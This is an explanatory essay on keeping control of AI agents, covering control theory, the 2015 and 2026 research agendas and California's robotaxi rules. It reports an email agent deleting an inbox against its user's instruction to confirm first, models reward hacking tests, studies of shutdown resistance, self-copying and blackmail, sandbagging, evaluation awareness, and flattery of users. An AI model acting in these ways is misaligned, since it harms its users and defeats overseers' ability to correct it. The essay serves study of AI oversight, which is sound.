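# Keeping Control of Autonomous AI: The Research Problem and the Control of Deployment

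## What it means to control an AI system

Controlling an AI system means being able to set what it should do, see what it does, and correct or stop it in time. Companies now hand work to AI agents, which plan and take actions over several steps with little or no human supervision. People try to keep control of such systems in two ways. Researchers study how to build systems that humans can understand, steer and shut down. Regulators, companies and customers govern deployment by deciding where a finished system may run, who may use it and on what conditions.

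Those who govern deployment must decide whether a system may be used in a particular setting and on what conditions, while researchers are trying to find out whether they can build a system that people can still correct as it grows more capable.

A firm might connect an AI office agent to a mailbox and a bank account and tell it to answer routine email and pay invoices. The deployment question is whether the firm should let the agent pay anyone at all, and if so, up to what amount and with whose approval. The research question is whether a later version of the model inside it, much better at accounting and at writing persuasive email, will still accept a correction from the manager. Answering one question doesn't settle the other, because a spending cap can make a poorly understood model acceptable for small invoices, and a perfectly correctable model can still do damage if the firm gives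 it a bad instruction and nobody notices.

Something close to this happened in February 2026, when an email agent called OpenClaw started deleting the inbox of Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's "superintelligence" lab. She had told it to confirm with her before acting. Willison (2026) reproduced her account with a screenshot, which shows the agent running a command labelled "nuclear option" to bin every older message outside its keep list while Yue asks what is going on. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote, and she had to run to the computer that hosted it. Krebs on Security (2026) gave the same account from her posts. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), she lost hundreds of emails.

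### The control loop and its four conditions

Yue's trouble is easiest to describe with an old idea from engineering, the control loop. A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) generalise this loop to sensing, decision-making and intervention, and argue that a company or a government needs one too.

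An AI agent involves two of these loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, the agent reads an invoice, selects an action and sends a payment. In the outer loop, a person watches the payments, decides whether something is wrong and steps in if it is. Yue could observe and decide, but her loop failed at intervention because the only stop that worked was in another room.

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, since it happens anyway. Chin and colleagues also write control as a function f(g, s), which takes a goal g and a system s for pursuing it and returns yes or no. Someone is in control of goal g if they have some system s for which f(g, s) = yes, where "yes" means a high chance of success, not a guarantee. The notation is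 mainly useful for showing that control applies to particular goals, so the office firm might be in control of its email but not its payments.

Controlling an AI system requires four conditions. The first is that someone can set its goals and reset them when circumstances change. Suppose a firm tells its agent to pay every invoice within five days, then learns that a fraudster is copying a supplier's letterhead. If the only person who can edit the instruction is on leave, or if the agent keeps following the old instruction after the edit, the firm has lost this part of control. Goals can also change for the worse without anyone deciding to change them. A firm that set out to pay suppliers correctly may find, a year later, that it is really trying to clear as many invoices as possible.

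The loop must also work. The firm's log might record the amount of each payment but not the receiving account, which is a failure of sensing. The manager might get thirty alerts at once and freeze. Or the stop button might take effect a minute after the money has gone. Chin and colleagues draw on a 1970 theorem by the cyberneticians Conant and Ashby, which they read as requiring a decision-maker to have a good model of whatever it is trying to regulate. A manager who doesn't know how the agent matches invoices to orders can watch every payment and still not know which one to stop.

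One condition for control is requisite variety. Ashby argued in 1956 that a regulator needs a range of responses wide enough to match the disturbances it meets. A heater that copes with a cold evening may fail in a blizzard, and a thermostat that takes readings too rarely will fail in any weather. If the office agent sends 400 payments an hour and the clerk who checks them can examine only 40, nine in ten go out unexamined, however careful the clerk is. Chin and colleagues separate intrinsic variety (what a system can do) from effective variety (what it will do in practice), and only effective variety counts. For example, the firm may have a switch that freezes every payment but never use it because it would also stop the payroll.

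Finally, the goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole. Chin and colleagues call two goals aligned if pursuing one helps achieve the other, and misaligned if pursuing one jeopardizes the other. The office agent might have an email component tuned for quick, friendly replies and a payments component tuned to avoid fraud. If a supplier complains, the email component might promise the money today even though the payments component's checks take three days. Both components are doing their jobs, but the firm must now break a promise or skip a check. Tighter rules can keep the parts aligned, but they usually narrow the range of responses. For example, if a human must approve every payment, the agent is easier to control but much less useful.

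No one meets these conditions perfectly, and Chin and colleagues conclude that absolute control does not exist. A shepherd, for example, controls the flock without controlling each sheep. The framework is best treated as a checklist for sorting failures. It has not been tested experimentally, and Chin and colleagues accept that one breakdown can often fit under several of the four headings. Still, it requires anyone who says that a system is "under control" to specify who controls it and with respect to which goal.

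### Alignment, reward and unintended goals

AI researchers usually use "alignment" more narrowly than Chin and colleagues do, to mean making a system's behaviour, and its goals if it has any, match what its designers intend. This is difficult because designers cannot simply write their intentions into a modern model, which learns from data. Training adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections until its outputs score well. One common method is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, in which developers reward some outputs, penalise others, and change the model so that it earns more reward.

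A score can come apart from the intention behind it. Reward hacking, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it, happens when a model finds a shortcut that scores well without fulfilling the intended goal. If developers rewarded an email agent for an empty inbox, deleting everything would earn full marks. (Nothing in the accounts of Yue's case shows that this was the cause there.)

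Training can also go wrong when the reward seems correct. The same report describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Training had never separated "get the coin" from "go to that spot", so more tests in the original levels would not have shown which one the agent had learned. Similarly, months of good behaviour on ordinary invoices don't show what the office agent would do with a strange one.

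### Control before the act, oversight after it

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight. It defines control as operational action taken before or during a system's operation to prevent failures. Oversight either reviews what has already happened or works at the level of policy and governance. The paper uses "supervision" for the two together. Many laws and company policies ask for "human oversight", and people often use that phrase as if it meant control.

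In the office, a rule that blocks any payment above $1,000 until the manager approves it is control, while a monthly audit of the bank statement is oversight. The audit may be enough where the firm can undo a mistake, and Manheim and Homewood give the example of banks that catch a fraud late and reverse the transaction. It doesn't help once a confidential email has reached a competitor. Manheim and Homewood also point out that preventative oversight ultimately requires control, because an alarm prevents harm only if somebody can act on it. Adding a person doesn't guarantee control if that person's approval is only a formality.

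The line between control and oversight is somewhat blurred. Manheim and Homewood describe a factory where a human inspector rejects faulty products. Managers can describe this as an automated line with oversight, or as one larger system in which the inspector is part of the control. Manheim and Homewood say the choice is partly a management decision. In either case, one should check whether someone can detect the fault and intervene before it does harm.

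Other writers define control differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) defines it as monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where needed. This excludes safety training, which Manheim and Homewood count as control because it acts in advance. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) discusses "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons. It requires that people understand the system, can intervene, and can trace responsibility for what it does. A firm would fail that standard if a clerk could halt payments but nobody answered for the errors. Casper and Mindermann warn that authors use non-equivalent definitions, so two reports that call a system "controlled" may be making different claims.

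### Autonomy and generality

How hard an AI system is to control depends a good deal on its autonomy and generality. Autonomy is how much it plans and does without a human approving each step. Generality is the range of tasks it can do, which is wide for general-purpose AI, either as built or after people adapt it. Casper and Mindermann add intelligence, the ability to accomplish goals, and argue that systems with all three traits are the hardest to align or control. A robotic lawn mower is highly autonomous but has little generality or intelligence. They think even a future self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would pose a negligible risk of loss of control, because it would only drive. This claim is about whether people could regain control of the car, which could still hit someone.

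Generality makes an AI system harder to control automatically. Manheim and Homewood argue that to do without a human in the loop, engineers must formalise the relevant systems and every scenario in which the limits need to apply. Engineers do this routinely for a fuel injector, but nobody can do it for an agent that reads arbitrary email, since anyone in the world can email it and create a new kind of situation. The firm can reduce the problem by running the agent in a confined environment (a "sandbox"), removing abilities that the job doesn't need, or choosing a less capable model. Each measure makes the agent less useful, but for invoices the tradeoff may well be worthwhile.

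### From training to use

Before the firm sees the model inside its office agent, developers collect data and use it to train a base model, which takes weeks or months. They then alternate further training with tests until the results meet their specification, and add tools, filters and an interface to make a usable system. They may use that system within their own company (internal use) before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. After release, they monitor the system and issue updates, which can involve more training.

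Deployment rules, such as spending caps and approval steps, usually begin at release, when people outside the developer get access. By then, training has already shaped whatever tendencies the model has, and the developer's own staff may have been using it for months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders can see little of this internal use. One exception to this timing is a draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted by Manheim and Homewood, which would have had developers assess systemic risks before the final training run at the latest.

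How a developer releases a model also affects what the developer can do later. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can patch or withdraw it. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone can run a copy and retrain it to remove the safeguards, and the developer generally has no oversight of how people use their copies.

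### Losing control, suddenly or by degrees

There is no agreed definition of "loss of control". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) collected definitions and found them too diverse to yield a common one. The EU's code of practice, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a stricter definition, in which one or more general-purpose systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Yue's agent does not meet this stricter definition, because Yue could regain control by running to the next room.

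*Signals in the Noise* (2026) recounts that the older literature mostly treated loss of control as a threshold that a sufficiently capable system either crosses or doesn't. Control can also be lost gradually, through drift, through dependency and as people are displaced from decisions. For example, the office agent might work well for five years while the accounts staff leave and nobody replaces them. By the end, the stop button would still work, but no one could run the payments by hand, even though the agent had never resisted anybody.

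The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three ingredients of a sudden and severe loss of control: capabilities that could undermine control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment environment that gives the opportunity. Alignment research mainly addresses propensity. Deployment rules address the environment by limiting how critical the setting is, what the system can access and what it has permission to do. Experts disagree about how likely such a loss of control is. Some consider even human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first.

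Much of this debate is about losing control of the AI itself. Chin and colleagues argue that people ultimately need to control the things they care about, such as food, money or working courts, and that they can lose control of these even while their own AI stays under control. A firm's agent might obey every instruction while other people's agents overwhelm its accounts department with plausible fake invoices. Chin and colleagues point to courts and research journals that face similar floods of AI-generated material. Their definition is very broad, and they accept that it makes loss of control something that has been possible for a long time. It is therefore a poor guide to which losses are catastrophic.

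Limits on use can also work when nobody understands the agent, which supports the view that ordinary controls on use are enough. If the bank refuses to move more than $500 a day, for example, the firm's money is fairly safe. But the agent also writes the firm's email, so the cap protects the money only as long as the agent cannot persuade the bank to raise it by writing in the manager's name.

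## Two research agendas, 2015 and 2026

Researchers were worrying about control long before anyone had built an AI agent. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued that people can lose control of a machine simply because it is faster than they are. He pointed out that a driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even though the car could have stopped.

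Wiener saw that a working off switch is not enough. He compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, who has healthy muscles but cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position. In the same way, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off." He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

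Wiener thought machines that learn made this worse, because their designers no longer understood how they reached their conclusions. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, IBM's checkers program could already beat the man who programmed it. Wiener advised that if we can't interrupt a machine in time, we had better be sure that we have given it the purpose we really want, but he didn't say how to be sure. The computer scientist Stuart Russell later took up the same worry and put "the problem of control" in the subtitle of his 2019 book, *Human Compatible*. By then he had already helped turn this worry into a list of research questions.

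### The 2015 priorities

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) first appeared in *AI Magazine* in 2015, and over 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting its priorities. The article's topics included unemployment, privacy, autonomous weapons and liability for driverless car crashes. Its computer science section divided the ways a system might fail to do what people want into problems of verification, validity, security and control.

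Verification addresses the question "Did I build the system right?" Russell and colleagues gave the example of seL4, the core program of an operating system, which researchers checked mathematically against a formal specification to give a strong guarantee against crashes. Such a proof has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". For seL4, φ describes a known computer, but for a robot it has to describe a world that the designer only partly knows. Verification is also harder for systems that learn. Theorists can sometimes show that a learned rule has an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, but mostly in unrealistically simple settings, and meaningful guarantees need enormous amounts of data.

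Validity concerns the question "Did I build the right system?" Suppose someone tells a robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible, and it can empty its own container. It will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. The owner should have asked for a clean floor. A proof that the robot satisfies its specification, ψ, would not catch this mistake, because the mistake is in ψ. Nor can anyone prove that ψ is right, since there is no formal definition of "beneficial" to check it against.

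Security means keeping unauthorised people from manipulating a system. Russell and colleagues also counted the system itself as a long-term threat. If the problems of validity and control remained unsolved, developers might have to run a system inside a "container", much like the sandbox described earlier. Russell and colleagues suggested designing the system and its container together, in case a container that works for every system proved too hard to build.

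The last area, control, covers the question "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" The near-term example was a car that returns control to its driver. Designers have to work out when and how it should do so, and more generally which decisions most deserve a person's limited attention.

The worry about more capable systems was that they might resist being fixed. The argument was that a system selects whatever actions best complete its task, and it won't complete the task if people switch it off or give it another job. Avoiding shutdown is therefore a natural subgoal, even though nobody gave the system a wish to survive. Gathering resources is another, because resources help with almost any task.

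Russell and colleagues proposed looking for "corrigible" systems, which do not behave this way. They suggested designing an agent's utility function, the numerical score it tries to maximise, so that the agent doesn't try to avoid being shut down or repurposed. They also suggested giving agents goals of limited scope, or seeing whether an agent that cares much less about the distant future has less use for resources. They also wanted experiments on simple systems that show these subgoals, and secure places to run them.

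They didn't claim that such systems were close. They compared the research to home insurance, which is worth buying even if the house probably won't burn down. They also recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This is a reasonable case for spending something, but it doesn't establish how much to spend or whether work on utility functions would be useful.

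### The 2026 Singapore Consensus

Eleven years later, Russell and Max Tegmark sat on the steering committee of a much larger effort, the second Singapore Consensus. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published it in July, after a meeting in Singapore on 18 and 19 May. Casper and Mindermann, whose definition of control appeared above, were two of its lead writers. More than 100 people from 13 countries took part, from AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba, government safety institutes, universities and civil society. Summer Yue of Meta, who had lost part of her inbox to an agent three months earlier, also contributed.

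They started from the previous year's version, *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). For both versions, the writers collected research proposals from the *International AI Safety Report* and similar documents, circulated a draft, revised it over several rounds of comments, and tried to keep what a broad range of researchers agreed on. This method is good for finding common ground but poor for ranking priorities. Bengio and colleagues report that contributors largely agreed on which problems are priorities, but not on how to order them. A topic's inclusion in the Consensus is therefore evidence that many experts think it worth studying, not that they expect the research to succeed.

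The Consensus has four areas:

- **Risk assessment** estimates how likely and how severe a harm is. Tests can reveal bad behaviour, but the worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower bound on the worst that a model can do. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's evaluations reportedly missed how far GPT-4o would go in flattering its users, which included affirming self-harm.
- **Development** covers specifying, building and checking a system, and it keeps the 2015 questions about building the system right and building the right system. In one newer result, researchers removed text about biological hazards from a model's training data. This made the model over ten times more resistant to learning the material later than safeguards added after training did.
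- **Control** has the narrow sense given earlier, monitoring and intervention. A filter that blocks a chatbot's unsafe answers is a simple case.
- **Societal resilience** assumes that some failures will get through. It includes faster repair of software flaws, shared reports of incidents, and ways to tell which agent did what online.

Song and colleagues had only three research areas and included resilience in the one on control. The 2026 group gave resilience its own area because, after a year of growing misuse and malfunction, they believed that prevention alone was not working well enough.

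The scope is narrower than in 2015. Bengio and colleagues leave out policy research because they set out to write a record of scientific agreement on technical priorities, "not a policy document". They also argue that rival companies and countries can share much safety research without losing much competitive advantage. Rivals can probably agree on research questions more easily than on rules. In their conclusion, though, Bengio and colleagues call technical solutions alone "far from sufficient".

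The Consensus also leaves out self-driving cars, the leading example of control in 2015. It deals with general-purpose AI and says there is little risk of losing control of a car that can only drive.

### Loss of control and AI overseers

The first priority for research on loss of control is to measure the abilities that would let a system undermine its overseers, such as hacking, persuasion, copying itself and acquiring money or computing power. Researchers also need to find out how often systems use these abilities, and to agree on "red lines" precise enough that a developer can tell when a model has crossed one. Bengio and colleagues admit that this work is still much more prediction than empirical science.

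They also describe how people could lose control of AI without the AI rebelling, by deliberately releasing highly autonomous agents. Some agents already earn cryptocurrency to pay their running costs. Bengio and colleagues report "credible fears" among scientists that such systems could become something like an invasive species on the internet. In that case there might be no single operator who could shut the agents down, so their willingness to obey a shutdown command would matter little.

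A second group of priorities concerns AI that supervises other AI. By 2026, developers were using their own models internally to evaluate and oversee other models. If the firm with the payments agent buys a second model to check the first one's work, it needs some reason to trust the second model. Bengio and colleagues call this a core research gap, since nobody has verified that the overseers are themselves aligned. A developer can also lose track of how its own safety process works. The researchers want methods for verifying AI overseers, along with basic measurements that nobody yet makes rigorously, such as how often AI systems subvert the safety process and whether automated safety research is keeping up with automated work on capabilities.

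This part of the agenda comes with a warning about "safetywashing", which means using safety to justify research that has no net value for safety. Scalable oversight, in which weaker overseers judge the work of stronger systems, can be accused of this. A company that learns to supervise a more capable model can also build and sell one, and it may then build another that people can no longer check. I think this objection is strong because it applies to research that succeeds. Oversight research may still be useful, but the value of a new method depends on what developers do with it, which is a question for governance.

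The third group deals with systems that may work against their overseers. Researchers want tests that remain reliable when a model recognises them (evaluation awareness), underperforms on purpose, or only pretends during training to go along with its developers. They also want better ways for people to monitor a stronger model they don't trust, with help from weaker models they have more reason to trust. Another proposal is to use a non-agentic AI to screen an agent's actions and block the dangerous ones.

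A companion report on agents discusses how to shut them down. Bengio and colleagues advise developers to put the shutdown mechanism outside the agent's reasoning, so that stopping the agent never depends on its cooperation. People should be able to pause an agent, redirect it and reverse its actions, as well as shut it down. In a scheme from IBM, for example, operators first slow down an agent's use of its tools, then cut it off from sensitive resources, and shut it down only in critical cases.

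This is sensible advice, but the companion report's measures address only agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning. They leave out the case that had worried Russell and colleagues, in which an agent works exactly as engineered and is good at pursuing the wrong goal.

### From argument to measurement

The biggest change since 2015 is that researchers can now test some of these worries. In 2015, they deduced shutdown avoidance by reasoning about a rational agent. By 2026, Bengio and colleagues could cite experiments that measure resistance to shutdown and the ability to self-replicate, and controlled studies in which models tried to preserve themselves, copy themselves elsewhere or blackmail someone. The 2015 agenda had also warned that capable agents might try to manipulate their own rewards. In one case cited in the Consensus, a model wrote "let's hack" and found programs that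 passed the tests without solving the problems.

These results give some support to the original worry, but the behaviours appeared under specific circumstances, so we can't infer from them how often a model would do the same thing in ordinary use. The results also don't confirm the 2015 explanation, which was about an agent with a definite goal. Bengio and colleagues write that scientists still largely don't know what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have. For the same reason, it is unclear how developers who never wrote a utility function for their model could apply the proposal to design a safer one.

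Several of the 2015 problems remain open. Nobody can yet use formal proof to give strong assurances about how a frontier model (one of the most capable available) will behave. Specifying what people want is still difficult, even with approaches such as assistance games, in which an AI must infer its user's goals. Corrigibility is also unsolved. Song and colleagues gave it a heading in 2025 and explained that, even in theory, it is hard to ensure that an agent has no incentive to interfere with a shutdown. The 2026 chapter on control has no such heading, but neither version reports a solution.

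In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded from evidence published before December 2025 that current AI systems could not cause a loss of control (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). Agents at that time lost track of long tasks and couldn't reliably complete key steps in copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing. A loss of control would require several such abilities at once, over a long period and in the real world.

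That answer was bound to become outdated quickly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues noted that the length of task an agent can handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which means it had a little more than tripled each year. In July, Bengio and colleagues repeated the judgement that capabilities were insufficient, but cited the *International AI Safety Report* as their source, so this is not an independent finding.

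They also cited newer evidence that points the other way, including a 2026 paper, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which was much better at cyberattacks than earlier models. They treated these results as early evidence about component abilities, not as evidence that a full loss of control is possible. I would treat the February judgement as a fair description of the systems of 2025 but weak evidence about those of late 2026.

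### Failures that needed no new research

Many failures don't involve any of these open problems. In their summary, Bengio and colleagues state that many recent AI incidents were preventable with existing methods. These methods include further training, monitoring, and attacking a system before release to find its weaknesses. Elsewhere they say, more cautiously, that "some" incidents were likely preventable, and they give no count.

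Bengio and colleagues describe the science of preventing non-consensual sexual images, for example, as comparatively mature. Most closed models from reputable developers refuse requests to make them, but some commercial providers lacked effective safeguards. Open-weight models are harder to safeguard because users can remove the protections. Researchers had known for years how to prevent some of the past year's prominent incidents, but market incentives alone were not enough to make companies do it.

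This is a reason not to treat every failure as a gap in research. Where a known method would have worked, requiring companies to use it may well do more good than another research grant. Yue's deleted email is probably another such case, since a stop command that works from a phone doesn't require a scientific breakthrough. But a regulator cannot require companies to verify AI overseers when nobody yet knows how.

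## Driverless cars in California: permits, limits and recalls

Regulators can already require a lot of a company that runs driverless cars. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, carries paying passengers around California with nobody in the driver's seat. Its cars are highly autonomous but have almost no generality, so they are a fair test of how much control people can get from deployment rules without first solving corrigibility or scalable oversight.

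### Permits and the operating domain

Two state agencies have to agree before a driverless taxi can charge for rides. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may use public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry passengers in them. In August 2026, the DMV had already approved a larger area for Waymo, but Waymo still had to seek the commission's approval for an updated passenger safety plan (CPUC, 2026).

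California's DMV rewrote its rules on 28 April 2026. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test its cars first with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to deploy them. For ordinary cars, each testing stage requires 50,000 miles. The company must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the cars' hardware, software and operation are safe.

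The application must also define the car's operational design domain, or operating domain for short, which is the set of conditions in which the company has designed the car to drive itself. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the company to list any conditions that the car can't handle reliably, such as snow, fog or construction zones. The company must also certify that the car cannot drive itself outside the operating domain, and describe what the car will do if conditions change during a trip, such as moving out of traffic and stopping.

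A permit covers only that domain. The company must drive at least 25,000 test miles in the new domain and apply again before it adds new types of road, areas or hours, or raises the top speed by more than 15 mph. The DMV bases its decision on the company's own information and certifications, although it can consult outside experts about the safety case.

### Reports, remote staff and recalls

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, has required crash reports from driverless car companies since 2021. California now requires companies to send crash data to the DMV too, and will keep doing so even if the federal government drops its rule. Companies must also report how far their cars drive and each time one gets stuck in a traffic lane. Before these requirements, the DMV heard about stuck cars only from social media and the news, according to the California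 State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

When a car can't manage a situation, a remote assistant at the company can give it information or a new goal, but the car still does the driving. A remote driver operates the car from a distance. The DMV sets training and licence standards for both jobs. Remote staff can deal with only a limited number of cars at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stopped for at least two minutes on 1,593 occasions. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. Like the payment clerk, the company's remote staff lacked requisite variety. Since July 2026, companies have had to answer emergency calls within 30 seconds and order their cars out of an area within two minutes of a message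 from emergency officials.

If the cars prove dangerous, the DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke the permit. Until April 2026, according to the California State Assembly paper, it could only suspend or revoke a permit, and it was reluctant to do either. In August 2023, cars from a rival company, Cruise, blocked emergency crews, and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. That October, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet, and the DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash.

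The DMV can now reduce the size of a fleet, keep it off certain roads, limit its hours or require a person on board. It can do this immediately if the cars pose an "imminent hazard". To get the restriction lifted, the company must submit data on how it has fixed the problem.

Recalls are a federal matter. A company that finds a safety defect reports it to NHTSA and sends the DMV a copy the same day. The remedy for a robotaxi is often new software, which the company can install across its fleet, but an update doesn't always fix the problem. In December 2025, Waymo issued a software recall because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after the date on which Waymo said it had fully installed the fix. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA began looking into whether the recall had worked.

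### The freeway ban of November 2026

Waymo began offering freeway rides to some customers in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix on 12 November 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). In May 2026 it paused these rides to improve how the cars responded to construction zones. ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reported that the company recalled almost 4,000 cars in June. Waymo resumed freeway rides later that year.

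On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the next day, on Interstate 280, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down.

The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It said the cars had kept entering active work zones "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions" (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). Before the cars can return, Waymo must provide evidence that they can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

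The DMV has no authority outside California, but Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin while it evaluated the cars' performance. It kept carrying passengers on ordinary streets and continued freeway testing with trained specialists behind the wheel.

About a week after the ban, Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA covering all 4,488 of its driverless cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). It filed one because cars failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, and the other because cars had entered closed freeway lanes 11 times. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, reported on 28 November that Waymo had no final fix for the freeway problem and that the cars were staying off freeways for now.

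The case supports the view that ordinary controls on use are enough. Within a week, the DMV removed the one type of road where the cars were failing and left the rest of the service running. It didn't need to know why the software mishandled a closed lane. Waymo says the incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

However, the ban came only after a pause, a recall and a set of corrections that hadn't worked. Learning by trial and error was tolerable because the cars happened not to hit any workers, and because even a fatal crash would have caused harm on only one stretch of road.

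### Waymo's record on city streets

Waymo's own comparison of its cars with human drivers covers the 271.3 million miles the cars had driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The cars had 0.67 crashes in which anyone was injured per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. That is 82% fewer, or 841 fewer crashes over that distance.

The comparison group is the average human driver of a passenger vehicle in the same areas, which includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Sober, attentive drivers would have fewer crashes. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and adjusts for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. These choices are reasonable, but Waymo made them and has an interest in the result.

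*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports a similar result, with 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles. The researchers had to remove hundreds of redundant records and judge which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. The institute's president said the reporting system wasn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

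Neither comparison includes freeways. Waymo has driven too few miles on them, and Collision Repair Mag notes that Waymo didn't use them at all during the institute's study period. Both studies also count only crashes, so a car that enters a work zone without hitting anyone doesn't affect the results. Waymo's cars can therefore be much safer than human drivers on city streets and still warrant a ban from freeways.

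### How many miles would be enough?

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so measuring their rate takes far more driving. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it was no deadlier than human drivers. They used the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − F)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, n must be large enough that a fleet as deadly as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of such a clean record:

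(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F)

The top of the fraction is about −3.0. Because F is tiny, the bottom is almost exactly −F, so n is about 3.0 / F. With F at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, n is about 275 million miles. The fleet has to drive, without causing a death, the distance over which human drivers would cause about three. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to go that far.

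This is a minimum, because the same method requires about 435 million miles if the fleet causes one death along the way. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. Waymo says it hasn't yet driven enough to compare deaths, although its 271.3 million miles may look close to the minimum.

The 50,000 test miles that California requires at each stage can reveal a car that drives badly, but they are only 1/5,500 of the minimum needed to show that a car kills fewer people than human drivers do. The DMV therefore has to rely on the safety case before deployment and on reports afterwards.

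### From cars to general-purpose agents

The calculation needs several assumptions, all safer for a car than for an office agent. One is that the system stays the same. Waymo updates its software and pools all the versions in its safety figures, which is acceptable if each version drives much like the last. An office agent can change far more from one week to the next, because the developer can replace the model inside it and the firm can give it new tools, so its past record may be of little use.

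The test miles also have to resemble the miles the fleet will drive later. Waymo's record on city streets wasn't enough to show how its cars would do on freeways, and the cities in its figures get hardly any snow. The operating domain reduces this problem by limiting the cars to conditions like those in which the company tested them, but an agent that takes email from anyone has no such limit on what it encounters.

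The formula also treats each mile as independent of the others, but cars with the same software can all fail together, as they did in the San Francisco blackout. Similarly, if thousands of firms use copies of one AI agent, an attacker who finds an email that fools one copy can send the same email to all of them.

This approach requires harms that people can count and society can survive. Police record road deaths, so other people can learn from them. If an agent sends a confidential email to the wrong person, the mistake may never be discovered. Society may not survive a catastrophic loss of control, so nobody can estimate the rate of such events by waiting for several to happen.

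The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is watching. This is reasonable for a robotaxi but doubtful for general-purpose models that can recognise a test, so a million clean trials of such a model might mostly show how it behaves when tested.

Most of California's legal instruments don't depend on these assumptions, so they carry over to AI agents better than the statistics do. A firm can treat its agent's permissions as an operating domain. It might let the agent draft email at first, and require new testing and approval before connecting it to the bank account. If the payments go wrong, the firm can cut off access to the account and still let the agent draft email, much as the DMV did with freeways. The firm should enforce that limit at the bank rather than in the agent's own software.

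Incident reporting would also work for AI agents, provided that companies report how much their agents are used. The IIHS researchers had crash reports from several companies but could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company had published its mileage.

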